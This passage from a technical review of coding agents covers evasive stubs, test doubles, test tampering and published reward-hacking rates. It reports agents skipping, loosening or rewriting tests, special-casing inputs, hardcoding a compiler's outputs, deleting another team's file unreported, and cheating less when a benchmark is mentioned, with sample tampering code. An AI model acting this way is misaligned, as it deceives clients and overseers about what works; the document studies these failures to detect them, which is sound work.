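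The third case combines an honest comment with a false report. A function returns `True` under the comment "in a real implementation, check the database", and the agent's summary lists voucher checking as done. The stub is evasive because a shop owner who reads only the summary will believe the check exists. The comment doesn't prove that the agent knew the check was missing when it wrote the summary. On long tasks, the agent's software may condense earlier parts of the record, so the agent may no longer have had the comment in front of it.

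An ordinary bug can pass the tests as easily as a stub can. Yao and colleagues audited solutions to a task that added a cookie store to httpx, a Python library for web requests. The store had to send secure cookies only over HTTPS, but one agent's code also sent them over `wss`, the encrypted WebSocket protocol, which the official tests didn't check. The code violates the request, but it isn't a stub, because it implements a general rule for deciding when to send a cookie and gets one protocol wrong.

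Bugs and stubs differ by degree, and the Open Library constant is a borderline case. The request said that its example conflict should record "one failure" and leave the notes unchanged, which an agent could have read as permission to abandon the whole update. Yao and colleagues therefore make no claim about the agent's intent and base their case on other failures, such as notes that should have moved but didn't. On balance, the constant looks like an evasive stub, because it takes the place of a count and the passing test makes it look like a count.

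In the last case, the test writers made a mistake. If the shop's price list gives 9 for a 3 kg parcel to zone A but a test expects 10, no function can satisfy both. In one of the faulty problems that Gomez used, the problem statement allowed any valid set of three positions, but the checker accepted only the set it had stored. An agent can follow the request and let the test fail, which leaves the conflict visible. If it adds a branch that returns 10 for that one parcel, it hides the conflict and the shop overcharges a customer. That branch is an evasive stub unless the agent reports it. If the agent corrects the test to 9, the code works and there is no stub, whether or not the agent had permission to change the test.

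### Copying a known fix

Agents can also pass tests by finding a published fix, since benchmarks often use old bugs from public projects. Copying the fix breaks the rules of the exercise but leaves no stub.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied this in 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. Gui blocked network access, removed all later changes from each project's history, and allowed the agents to read files but not edit them. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. Gui grades these searches by how far they depart from normal engineering. Looking through later versions for the fix is low severity, recovering deleted changes from the version-control system's raw storage is high, and searching the rest of the computer is critical.

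None of those searches could produce a stub, because the agents couldn't write any code. They also show why the two problems need different evidence. Gui counts it as honest for a model to write out a fix it remembers from its training data. That fix may match a copied one line for line, so only the transcript can show which it is. Purpose also matters more here. Gui accepts a routine command that lists a project's whole history, even if it reveals the fix, because the command wasn't aimed directly at the fix.

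Some agents in Gui's study were looking for hidden tests as well as for the fix. An agent that found such tests and hardcoded their answers would have used a forbidden route to write an evasive stub.

### What a detector needs to see

A detector for evasive stubs needs the code, the tests, the request and the agent's report. If any one is missing, the detector cannot distinguish some evasive stubs from honest ones.

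A detector needs the code because the request, the passing tests and the summary can look the same whether the agent wrote a pricing rule or a lookup table. It needs the tests because they determine what a pass can establish. If the shop had a test for PDF files, the empty export would fail it. The detector also needs the request to know whether the shop wanted a flat charge of 8 when the price service was down. It needs the summary because two identical voucher stubs, each with the same comment, differ only in whether the agent reported the check as missing or as done.

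The transcript is useful but not essential. It can reveal a plan or a copied fix, and it can help explain how a false report came about. But a detector that depended on it could not assess a finished project handed over without a transcript.

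## Stand-ins, fixtures and edited tests

A passing test is evidence that code works only if the test runs that code and checks for the right result. The shop's checkout test used a table of three prices in place of the price service, which was harmless because the test was meant to check the checkout code. In a different test, the same table could have hidden missing work. An agent can also change the test instead of the code.

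### Five kinds of test double

Code under test may receive values from a component it depends on, and it may send calls to that component. Meszaros calls these indirect inputs and indirect outputs. For the shop's checkout, the price that the service returns is an indirect input, and a request to the bank to charge a card is an indirect output. *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, an appendix to Meszaros's book, uses this distinction to separate the main kinds of test double. The shop could use all of them:

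| Kind | What it does | Example in the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dummy | fills a required slot, and nothing ever uses it | an empty customer record in a test that only adds up prices |
| Stub | supplies chosen values or errors | a price service that always returns 11 |
| Spy | records calls so that the test can check them afterwards | a mail sender that keeps a list of confirmations |
| Mock | compares calls with a list of expected ones and fails the test if they differ | a bank client that expects one charge of 31 |
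| Fake | does the real job in a simpler way | an order database held in memory |

In everyday use, many programmers call all of these mocks, although Fowler pointed out in 2007 that mocks are only one kind.

Stubs can help expose silent fallbacks. Meszaros calls a stub that deliberately produces errors a "saboteur". A test that replaced the price service with a saboteur would have run the line in version 4 of the shipping function that returns 5 after any failure.

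A mock can catch faults that don't affect a function's result. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that may ask a bank for authorisation up to three times, but should try again only after a timeout. In the test, the mock bank times out once and then approves the payment. A faulty version of the function asks a third time after the approval. It still returns the right result, so an assertion on the result passes, but a check for exactly two calls fails.

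A fixture is the fixed data or state that a test starts from, such as the 50 bottles in Fowler's warehouse or a broken voucher file that the shop keeps for testing. Fixtures are mostly hardcoded values, which isn't suspicious as long as the program itself doesn't depend on them.

Any of the five doubles may replace a component that the code under test depends on, but not the code under test itself. A stub suits a test that has to control what the component returns, and a mock or spy suits one that has to check how the component is called. A fake suits a test with many related reads and writes. Meszaros describes a team that replaced its database with in-memory tables and made its tests run 50 times faster. He also recommends at least one test without the double, because a test with a double runs the code in a different configuration from the one customers use.

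### When a double hides missing work

Suppose `voucher_is_valid` still raises `NotImplementedError`, and the agent writes this test for it:

```python
def test_voucher_check(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(shop, "voucher_is_valid",
                        lambda code: code == "SPRING10")
    assert shop.voucher_is_valid("SPRING10")
    assert not shop.voucher_is_valid("FREE")
```

The first statement replaces the function with a one-line stand-in while the test runs, so both assertions check the stand-in, and the test passes whatever the real function does. A shop owner who sees a passing test for vouchers will assume that somebody wrote the voucher check, so the test turns a legitimate stub into an evasive one without changing the stub's code. The same swap would be fine in a test of the checkout, which could enter SPRING10 and confirm that the total falls by 10%.

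A double can also replace the right component but behave differently from it. Suppose the real price service quotes in cents, but the agent's stub returns 11 for a price of 11. The checkout adds 20, and its test passes with a total of 31. On the live site, the service returns 1,100 and the total is 1,120, because nobody wrote the conversion from cents. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) notes that mocks give assurance only if they match the real implementation, and that keeping them matched is hard as the real code changes. Programmers can guard against this by running the same tests against the fake and the real component.

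The most damaging case is a double that ends up in production:

```python
def checkout_total(goods, weight, zone, quote=fake_quote):
```

If `fake_quote` is the three-price table from the test and the live site calls this function without the last argument, customers get the test's prices. An in-memory order database is worse because it works in every test and demonstration, then loses all orders when the server restarts. Meszaros describes a related practice in older languages that make it hard to swap components. Programmers using them often put "if testing" branches into the production code, and someone can leave such a branch switched on.

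### Whether agents mock too much

Hora and Robbes measured how often agents add doubles to real projects. They narrowed about 114,000 active GitHub repositories to 2,168 in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript with configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. These repositories had about 1.25 million commits from 2025. The researchers attributed a commit to an agent if it listed one as author or co-author. They counted a commit as adding a mock if it put a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" into a test file, so their "mocks" include all five kinds of double.

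| | Agents' commits | Other commits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Share that add or change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Share of those test commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% |

As a share of all commits, about 8% of the agents' commits and 3% of the others added mocks.

The difference is smaller within individual projects. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits with new mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, which Hora and Robbes call a small effect. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the figures were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect. Part of the overall gap probably comes from the kinds of project that use agents.

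These findings don't show that agents were hiding anything, because the researchers detected mocks by name and didn't judge whether each one was appropriate. They suspect that agents overuse mocks because tests with mocks are easier to generate, but they leave the quality of the tests to future work. Agents may also have legitimate reasons to use mocks. An agent in a closed environment can't call the shop's bank, and a test that did might charge a real card. Ning and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in 83% of tests with mocks, the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable.

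Some project owners ask for mocks. Home Assistant, a home automation project, tells agents to mock outside services, and 61 of the agents' 87 test commits there added mocks. The browser automation project browser-use instead tells agents to use real objects for everything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks in that project, two of which seemed to break the rule. An agent that breaks such a rule disobeys the project's instructions, but doing so doesn't in itself hide missing work.

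### Mocks that pass but check too little

In October 2026, Ning and colleagues studied the quality of test doubles, which the commit count does not measure. They took 59 Java test suites from 13 projects and 106 Python suites from 12 projects, and removed the code that creates the doubles, sets their responses and checks the calls made to them. Six language models and three coding agents then had to write the missing code. All three agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, which the researchers also tested on its own.

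Being able to run the tests helped the agents produce passing ones. In Java, DeepSeek alone produced passing tests in 44% of cases, compared with 71% to 89% for the agents. In Python, where DeepSeek alone already reached 87%, the agents ranged from 79% to 96%. Most of the agents' remaining failures came from a five-minute time limit.

But the tests that passed often differed from the originals. Ning and colleagues scored how closely they matched, with 100 for a perfect match. In Python, the agents averaged 82 for choosing which components to replace, 49 for the stubs' behaviour and 45 for the checks on calls. The hardest part of writing a stub was deciding what it should return. The agents scored 69 for picking the right operation to stub but only 49 for its output, and standalone models had the same weakness. The operation's name appears in the code under test, but the right return value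 depends on the situation the test is meant to create.

One task came from Tqsdk, a Python library for trading futures. The original test had a stand-in return a series of specific numbers with some values missing. The agent's version returned a series of ones. The test passed because its only assertion on the result compared lengths. A series of ones would be a reasonable stub if only length mattered. A low score doesn't always mean a bad test, since two different return values can work equally well.

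A second measurement avoids that problem. Ning and colleagues planted small faults in the code under test, such as a dropped call, a repeated call or two calls in the wrong order. They kept only the faults that the original tests caught through their checks on calls. In Python, the agents' passing tests caught 70% to 90% of these faults, and those that DeepSeek wrote alone caught 97.5%. In Java, the agents' tests caught 60% to 71% and DeepSeek's caught 69%. The Java comparison is less even because DeepSeek had far fewer passing tests. Still, the agents' Java tests passed more often than DeepSeek's but were no better at finding faults, and their Python tests were worse.

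The researchers then classified what had gone wrong in tests that ran successfully. A test could have several faults, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Fault | DeepSeek alone, Java | Agents, Java | DeepSeek alone, Python | Agents, Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or missing stub behaviour | 71.43% | 59.26% | 68.75% | 55.38% |
| Wrong or missing checks on calls | 42.86% | 66.67% | 50.00% | 81.54% |

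The samples were probably small, since all the Java percentages for DeepSeek alone are multiples of one seventh. Even so, the pattern matches what the agents did when they repaired tests. In a task from Zipkin, a system for tracing requests, the original test required exactly two calls to an operation. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, which failed, then changed it to "at least once", which passed. The correct repair was "exactly twice", but nothing in the error message favored it. The looser check accepts any number of calls above zero, so it would miss a bug that causes a third call.

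Omitting a check has the same effect. In MyBatis, a Java database library, one original test checked that the code read a value and did not call `wasNull`. The agent's test checked only that the code read the value. Both tests passed on the correct program, but when Ning and colleagues added a call to `wasNull`, only the original test failed.

When the time limit rose from five minutes to ten, the agents' average pass rate rose from 81% to 92% in Java and from 86% to 91% in Python, but the scores for checks on calls fell slightly. Ning and colleagues suggest that agents "may game runtime feedback", but agents could produce these results without intending to. An agent that edits a test until the error disappears will tend to end up with a weaker test, because there are usually more ways to remove a check than to correct it.

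### Legitimate test edits and tampering

Claude Code loosened a check that it had just written. It is riskier for an agent to edit a test that someone else supplied, because that test may be the only record of what the code should do.

A test edit is legitimate if it keeps the test in line with what people want from the program. The most common reason is a changed requirement. If the shop raises the base price for zone A from 3 to 4, the price of a 1 kg parcel rises from 5 to 6, and a test that still expects 5 has to change. Another reason is a mistake in the test, such as an expected price of 10 for a parcel listed at 9. Renaming a function also means updating every test that calls it.

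An agent can be right to loosen an assertion. Suppose a mock requires the checkout to call the price service exactly once, and the shop then asks for one retry after a timeout. The original assertion would fail on correct code. Meszaros warns that heavy use of test doubles produces such fragile tests, because they fix details that the program's users don't care about.

Tampering means changing a test so that wrong or missing code passes. Suppose an agent's shipping function uses zone A's base price for zone B as well. It returns 7 for a 2 kg parcel to zone B, and the test expects 9. Instead of fixing the function, the agent could delete the test or make one of these three edits:

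```python
# skipping the test
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
def test_zone_b():
    assert shipping_cost(2, "B") == 9

# loosening the assertion
def test_zone_b():
    assert shipping_cost(2, "B") > 0

# copying the current output into the expected value
def test_zone_b():
    assert shipping_cost(2, "B") == 7
```

Test tools usually report a skipped test as skipped, so a reader can still notice it. A deleted test leaves no trace in the results, and if the agent reports success, the owner has to compare the old and new files to discover the deletion. The loosened test still runs and is listed as passing. The copied value is the hardest to notice because the assertion looks as strict as before. It also makes the buggy result the expected one, so a programmer who later fixes the function will see the test fail and may undo the fix.

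Copying a program's output into a test can be legitimate. Some test tools store a program's current output, such as the text of a web page, and provide a command to update the stored copy after a change. Updating the copy is legitimate if someone has checked the new output against the requirement. If nobody has, the test can show only that the output hasn't changed since the last update.

As with evasive stubs, this definition of tampering depends on the effect of an edit and doesn't require a plan. It doesn't depend on permission either, so an agent that corrects a wrong test against the shop's instructions has disobeyed but hasn't tampered. Most of the test edits in Gomez's main experiment accompanied correct solutions, so a count of edited test files can't establish how often agents tamper.

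### Telling the two apart

The best evidence for judging an edited test is a requirement that exists independently of the agent's code. A reviewer can take the shop's price list, work out 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 for the parcel to zone B, and reject the edit to 7 without running anything. The price list also supports the edit from 10 to 9 for the 3 kg parcel to zone A. If the agent says the requirement changed, someone should be able to point to the message or document that changed it.

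A stated reason for changing or skipping a test helps when a reviewer can check it. "Flaky" means that a test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code, so the reviewer can run the old test 20 times. If it fails every time with the same wrong answer, the reason is false. "Skipped because the voucher database isn't available here" is easier to believe if the agent has no access to the database. Like a `NotImplementedError`, that skip marks a gap the owner can find. An unexplained edit isn't necessarily tampering, but the reviewer has to work out the reason from the code.

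The reviewer can also run the edited test on code that is known to be broken, as Ning and colleagues did with their planted faults. For the shipping function, the broken version could return 5 for every parcel:

| Edit | Does the price list support it? | Does the new test fail on the broken version? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 becomes 6 after the price rise | yes | yes | legitimate |
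| 10 becomes 9 for the 3 kg parcel | yes | yes | legitimate |
| "equals 9" becomes "greater than 0" | no | no | tampering |
| 9 becomes 7 for the parcel to zone B | no | yes | tampering |

The last row shows why running the tests on broken code isn't enough on its own. An assertion with a value copied from the agent's function fails for almost every wrong answer except the one that function gives. Reverting the agent's change to the program and rerunning the tests has a similar weakness, because the old program probably doesn't return 7 either. Finding the error requires comparing the copied value with the price list.

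Conversely, a reviewer who checks only the requirement may accept a test that is consistent with it but too weak to enforce it. Every shipping price is greater than 0, so the loosened assertion doesn't contradict the price list, but it no longer checks that the price is 9.

Sometimes there is no written requirement. An old test might check that a shop's prices are rounded up, while the new code rounds them to the nearest cent and nobody remembers which is right. A reviewer can't tell which is correct from the code and the test alone. The agent should leave the test failing and ask the shop, because changing the expected value would make the test enforce the agent's guess.

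## How often agents fake functionality

Published cheating rates for coding agents range from about 1% to above 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 produced both extremes in one study. Researchers choose different tasks, leave different opportunities to cheat, define cheating differently and calculate rates from different totals. Hardly any researchers count evasive stubs specifically, so most of the rates are only indirect evidence of how often agents fake functionality.

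### What the percentages count

The measured rate of cheating can vary widely with the choice of tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 article from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs. METR eventually found cheating in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because the agent could see the whole scoring function, but the tasks were also harder and the agent's software was different.

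METR probably missed some cases too. On RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it compared looking for suspiciously high scores with having a language model read the runs. The score check found three real cases and the language model found four, but together they found five.

The meaning of a cheating rate also depends on what it is a share of. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted cybersecurity challenges. When the prompt gave no warning against cheating, the models passed in 41.5% of runs on average, but passed without cheating in only 26.1%. Cheated passes were therefore about 15% of all runs and 37.1% of all passes. The models cheated by finding answers online or in the test system, so the study doesn't measure how often agents write stubs.

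Some figures come from user complaints rather than recorded agent runs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to sort them into categories. Test tampering appears in 45 of the complaints, or 1.2%. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the 1.2% can't be converted into a rate per task.

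### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the request

Researchers don't have to hunt for cheats if they set tasks that no agent can pass honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took two existing sets of programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the request. They made two kinds of alteration. For the shop's shipping function, which should charge 9 for a 2 kg parcel to zone B, they would look like this:

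```python
# one-off: change one expected value
assert shipping_cost(2, "B") == 10

# conflicting: add a contradictory copy
assert shipping_cost(2, "B") == 9
assert shipping_cost(2, "B") == 10
```

A function that follows the price list fails both versions, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating and use the pass rate as the cheating rate.

The researchers used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each task had a one-off and a conflicting version. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran those tests on the project's real fix and on the unrepaired code, and dropped any alteration that let either one pass. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

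The agents could read and edit the tests, and they could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. In the main experiments, their instructions put the request above the tests, forbade changes to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the request. GPT-5's results show how much the rate depends on the set-up:

| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
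| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, one-off | strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | strict, plus a formal way to stop | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | looser | 92% |

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with strict instructions, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%. The average for all eight models was 38%. All eight came out in 2025 and have newer successors, so these rates are out of date, the test design less so.

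### How the agents passed

Zhong and colleagues found four methods of cheating. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for the test's input, like the branches for particular parcels described earlier. The other two methods are stranger and suit the conflicting version, where no ordinary number can equal both 9 and 10.

An agent can write a class whose objects compare as equal to every string. GPT-5 did this in Django, a Python framework for websites, where a test expected one error code to match two different strings. An agent can also write code that counts calls and changes its answer, so that the shipping function would return 9 on the first call and 10 on the second. Claude Sonnet 3.7 put such a counter into Django's database code.

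GPT-5 and o3 used all four cheating methods on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and each method accounted for more than 14% of their cheats. More than 79% of the cheats by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were test edits.

How an agent cheats matters when counting stubs. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 disobeyed its instructions by correcting a wrong assertion, which is neither tampering nor an evasive stub. The other three methods put false behaviour into the program itself. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 had similar cheating rates on the conflicting tasks, but GPT-5 probably left many more evasive stubs.

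### Instructions, test access and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting contest problems. In the loosest, they asked the agent to implement the function and pass all the tests. In the strictest, they asked it to examine the tests critically and, if it found a flaw, to stop and explain it. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with looser prompting to 1% with the strictest prompt, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench.

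METR had less success with instructions. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs, according to a table that Rogero reprints. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 95% when METR asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, but that is only three more runs and may be chance. METR told the model what to avoid, whereas the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt also gave it something else to do, which may explain part of the difference, although the tasks were also very different. Kouremetis found that the harshest of three prompts cut a measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more under it.

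Letting agents stop and flag a task for a human helped the OpenAI models most. Agents did this by submitting a fixed phrase, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option gives agents an accepted way to hand in incomplete work honestly, which an all-or-nothing test score doesn't.

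Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but it couldn't stop special-casing. Feedback and repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a project fairly well before it can cheat in it.

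Not every pass is a cheat. Some agents passed without seeing the tests, apparently because their code accommodated unexpected uses. In another case, the task was to make Django stop using two outdated setting names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 let the old name keep priority and cited backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

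A bigger limitation is that clients' tests don't usually contradict their requests. ImpossibleBench measures what agents do when honest work is certain to fail, not how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Benchmarks with solvable tasks, such as EvilGenie, need hidden tests or model judges to detect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a compromise by planting known loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

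### Newer Claude models

Anthropic runs its own impossible coding problems and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Model | No special prompt | Prompt against hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

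Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had the lowest rates of any Anthropic model up to then. We can't compare these figures directly with those from ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how it built or scored the impossible tasks reported in an earlier system card.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports early results for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026. peralice ran the model on a benchmark of "honeypots", tasks with a tempting shortcut built in. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. Almost all the cheating came from two environments.

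In one environment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a model that rarely takes shortcuts on a recognisable test may take them more often in ordinary work.

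Anthropic has found related signs in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for the companion release, Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of whether the model behaves better or worse as a result, or by how much.

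In peralice's account, some runs that the grader had marked as cheating looked at first like false alarms because Fable 5.2's description of its solution sounded innocent. But the numbers in the description differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. A reviewer who read only the description would have cleared those runs.

### SpecBench: large programs and hidden tests

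In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write whole programs, which the agents could do without faking functionality. The 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. A working parser has about 1,500 lines of code, and a working kernel has about 110,000. Each agent got a written specification, starter code made of stubs, and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined the features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a hidden test could require all three in one query.

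The measure is the difference between two pass rates:

Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes, and s_test is the share of hidden tests that it passes. The specification requires the combinations, so a program that fully meets it has a gap of zero.

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, whatever model they ran on, but their scores on hidden tests were often far lower. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding software chose which draft to develop further. Gaps also grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000. The paper's summary reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in size. The detailed analysis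 gives 27 points and applies that figure to the 90th percentile, so it describes growth in the bad cases rather than the typical ones. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in gaps.

The clearest case of faked functionality came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The surrounding software selected drafts by their scores on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

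Fakes like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say the agent wasn't deliberately cheating in that case, but they still call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking.

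That is too broad for counting evasive stubs. The real compiler had a gap of 10 points, and nobody would call it a fake. Hidden tests that combine features are harder, so a program with bugs but no faked features will tend to lose points on them. The gap is more useful for measuring how far a good test report can overstate what a program does, which is a problem for the client even without deception.

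Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9 but raised the gap for the C compiler by 25 points. Better tests seem to help an agent that can do the work but lacks a reason to, and they may do little for one that can't.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The newest comparison of many models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and it covers 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios are spread over 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), supplies the figures for the Claude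 models and Grok:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to result from the choice of tasks, but smaller differences could. A single scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 points to its average, so one task could account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

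Little of this seems to concern stubs. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In his example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The agent did damage, but it had no missing function to disguise. A model's score therefore might not show how often it writes silent fallbacks, since a high score could mostly reflect recklessness with files.

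### Copying a shortcut that passed

Most of these rates come from agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) let agents see each other's work. As in ImpossibleBench, the programming problems included a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating on it. Agents in a team could open a shared record of earlier submissions, which labeled passing code "accepted".

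When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models.

Vaid found support for two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show agents how to pass. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without it. But rejection was a weak deterrent. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw such a cheat went on to cheat.

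The 94% depends heavily on who wrote the cheat, the problem and the model. In 48 of 84 cases, agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but they copied cheats that the experimenter had written in only 11 of 84. A study that plants an artificial hack could therefore find very little copying. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5, so this isn't a fixed difference between the two companies' models.

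Warnings reduced cheating more than rejection did. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after a second warning, 2 did. Vaid didn't study ordinary software projects, but an evasive stub that has passed review could plausibly encourage the next agent who reads the code to cheat too. That would be a reason to remove the stub, or at least attach a warning, even if the function is no longer in use.

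### Whether more capable models cheat more

Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. On ImpossibleBench, they generally did, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps. Rogero's review also cites a report by the code editor company Cursor, which found that more capable models cheated more often, except for the GPT models.

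Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. On SpecBench, a weak model that works honestly but fails the hidden tests looks like a cheat. These scoring methods bias the two benchmarks' trends in opposite directions, and neither benchmark isolates a model's willingness to cheat.

The Reward Hacking Benchmark, which Rogero also reviews, found that models that did not cheat on standard tasks may start cheating on harder variants. Developers tend to give stronger models harder work, so a model could cheat less on every fixed test while its users see as much cheating as before.

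METR's 2026 results, as Rogero reports them, give reason to doubt that agents will steadily cheat less. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, mostly by trying to steal the grading rubric. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same set-up on its main suite of software tasks. METR didn't consider GPT-5.6 Sol's results a robust measure of its capabilities.

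Five months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The tests are too different to show that the rate fell. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, so greater capability evidently doesn't have to mean a higher rate. How a company trains its models probably matters more. The main reason for doubt is that Fable 5.2's rate dropped from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, because training could also teach a model to cheat less mainly where it expects someone to check.

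## Checks on source code without running it

A cheating rate doesn't show whether a particular code change contains an evasive stub. The quickest way to look for one is static analysis, in which a program reads source code without running it, usually in seconds or less. But static analysis can only find patterns that someone has chosen in advance, and many of those patterns fit legitimate stubs better than evasive ones.

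### Searching for markers

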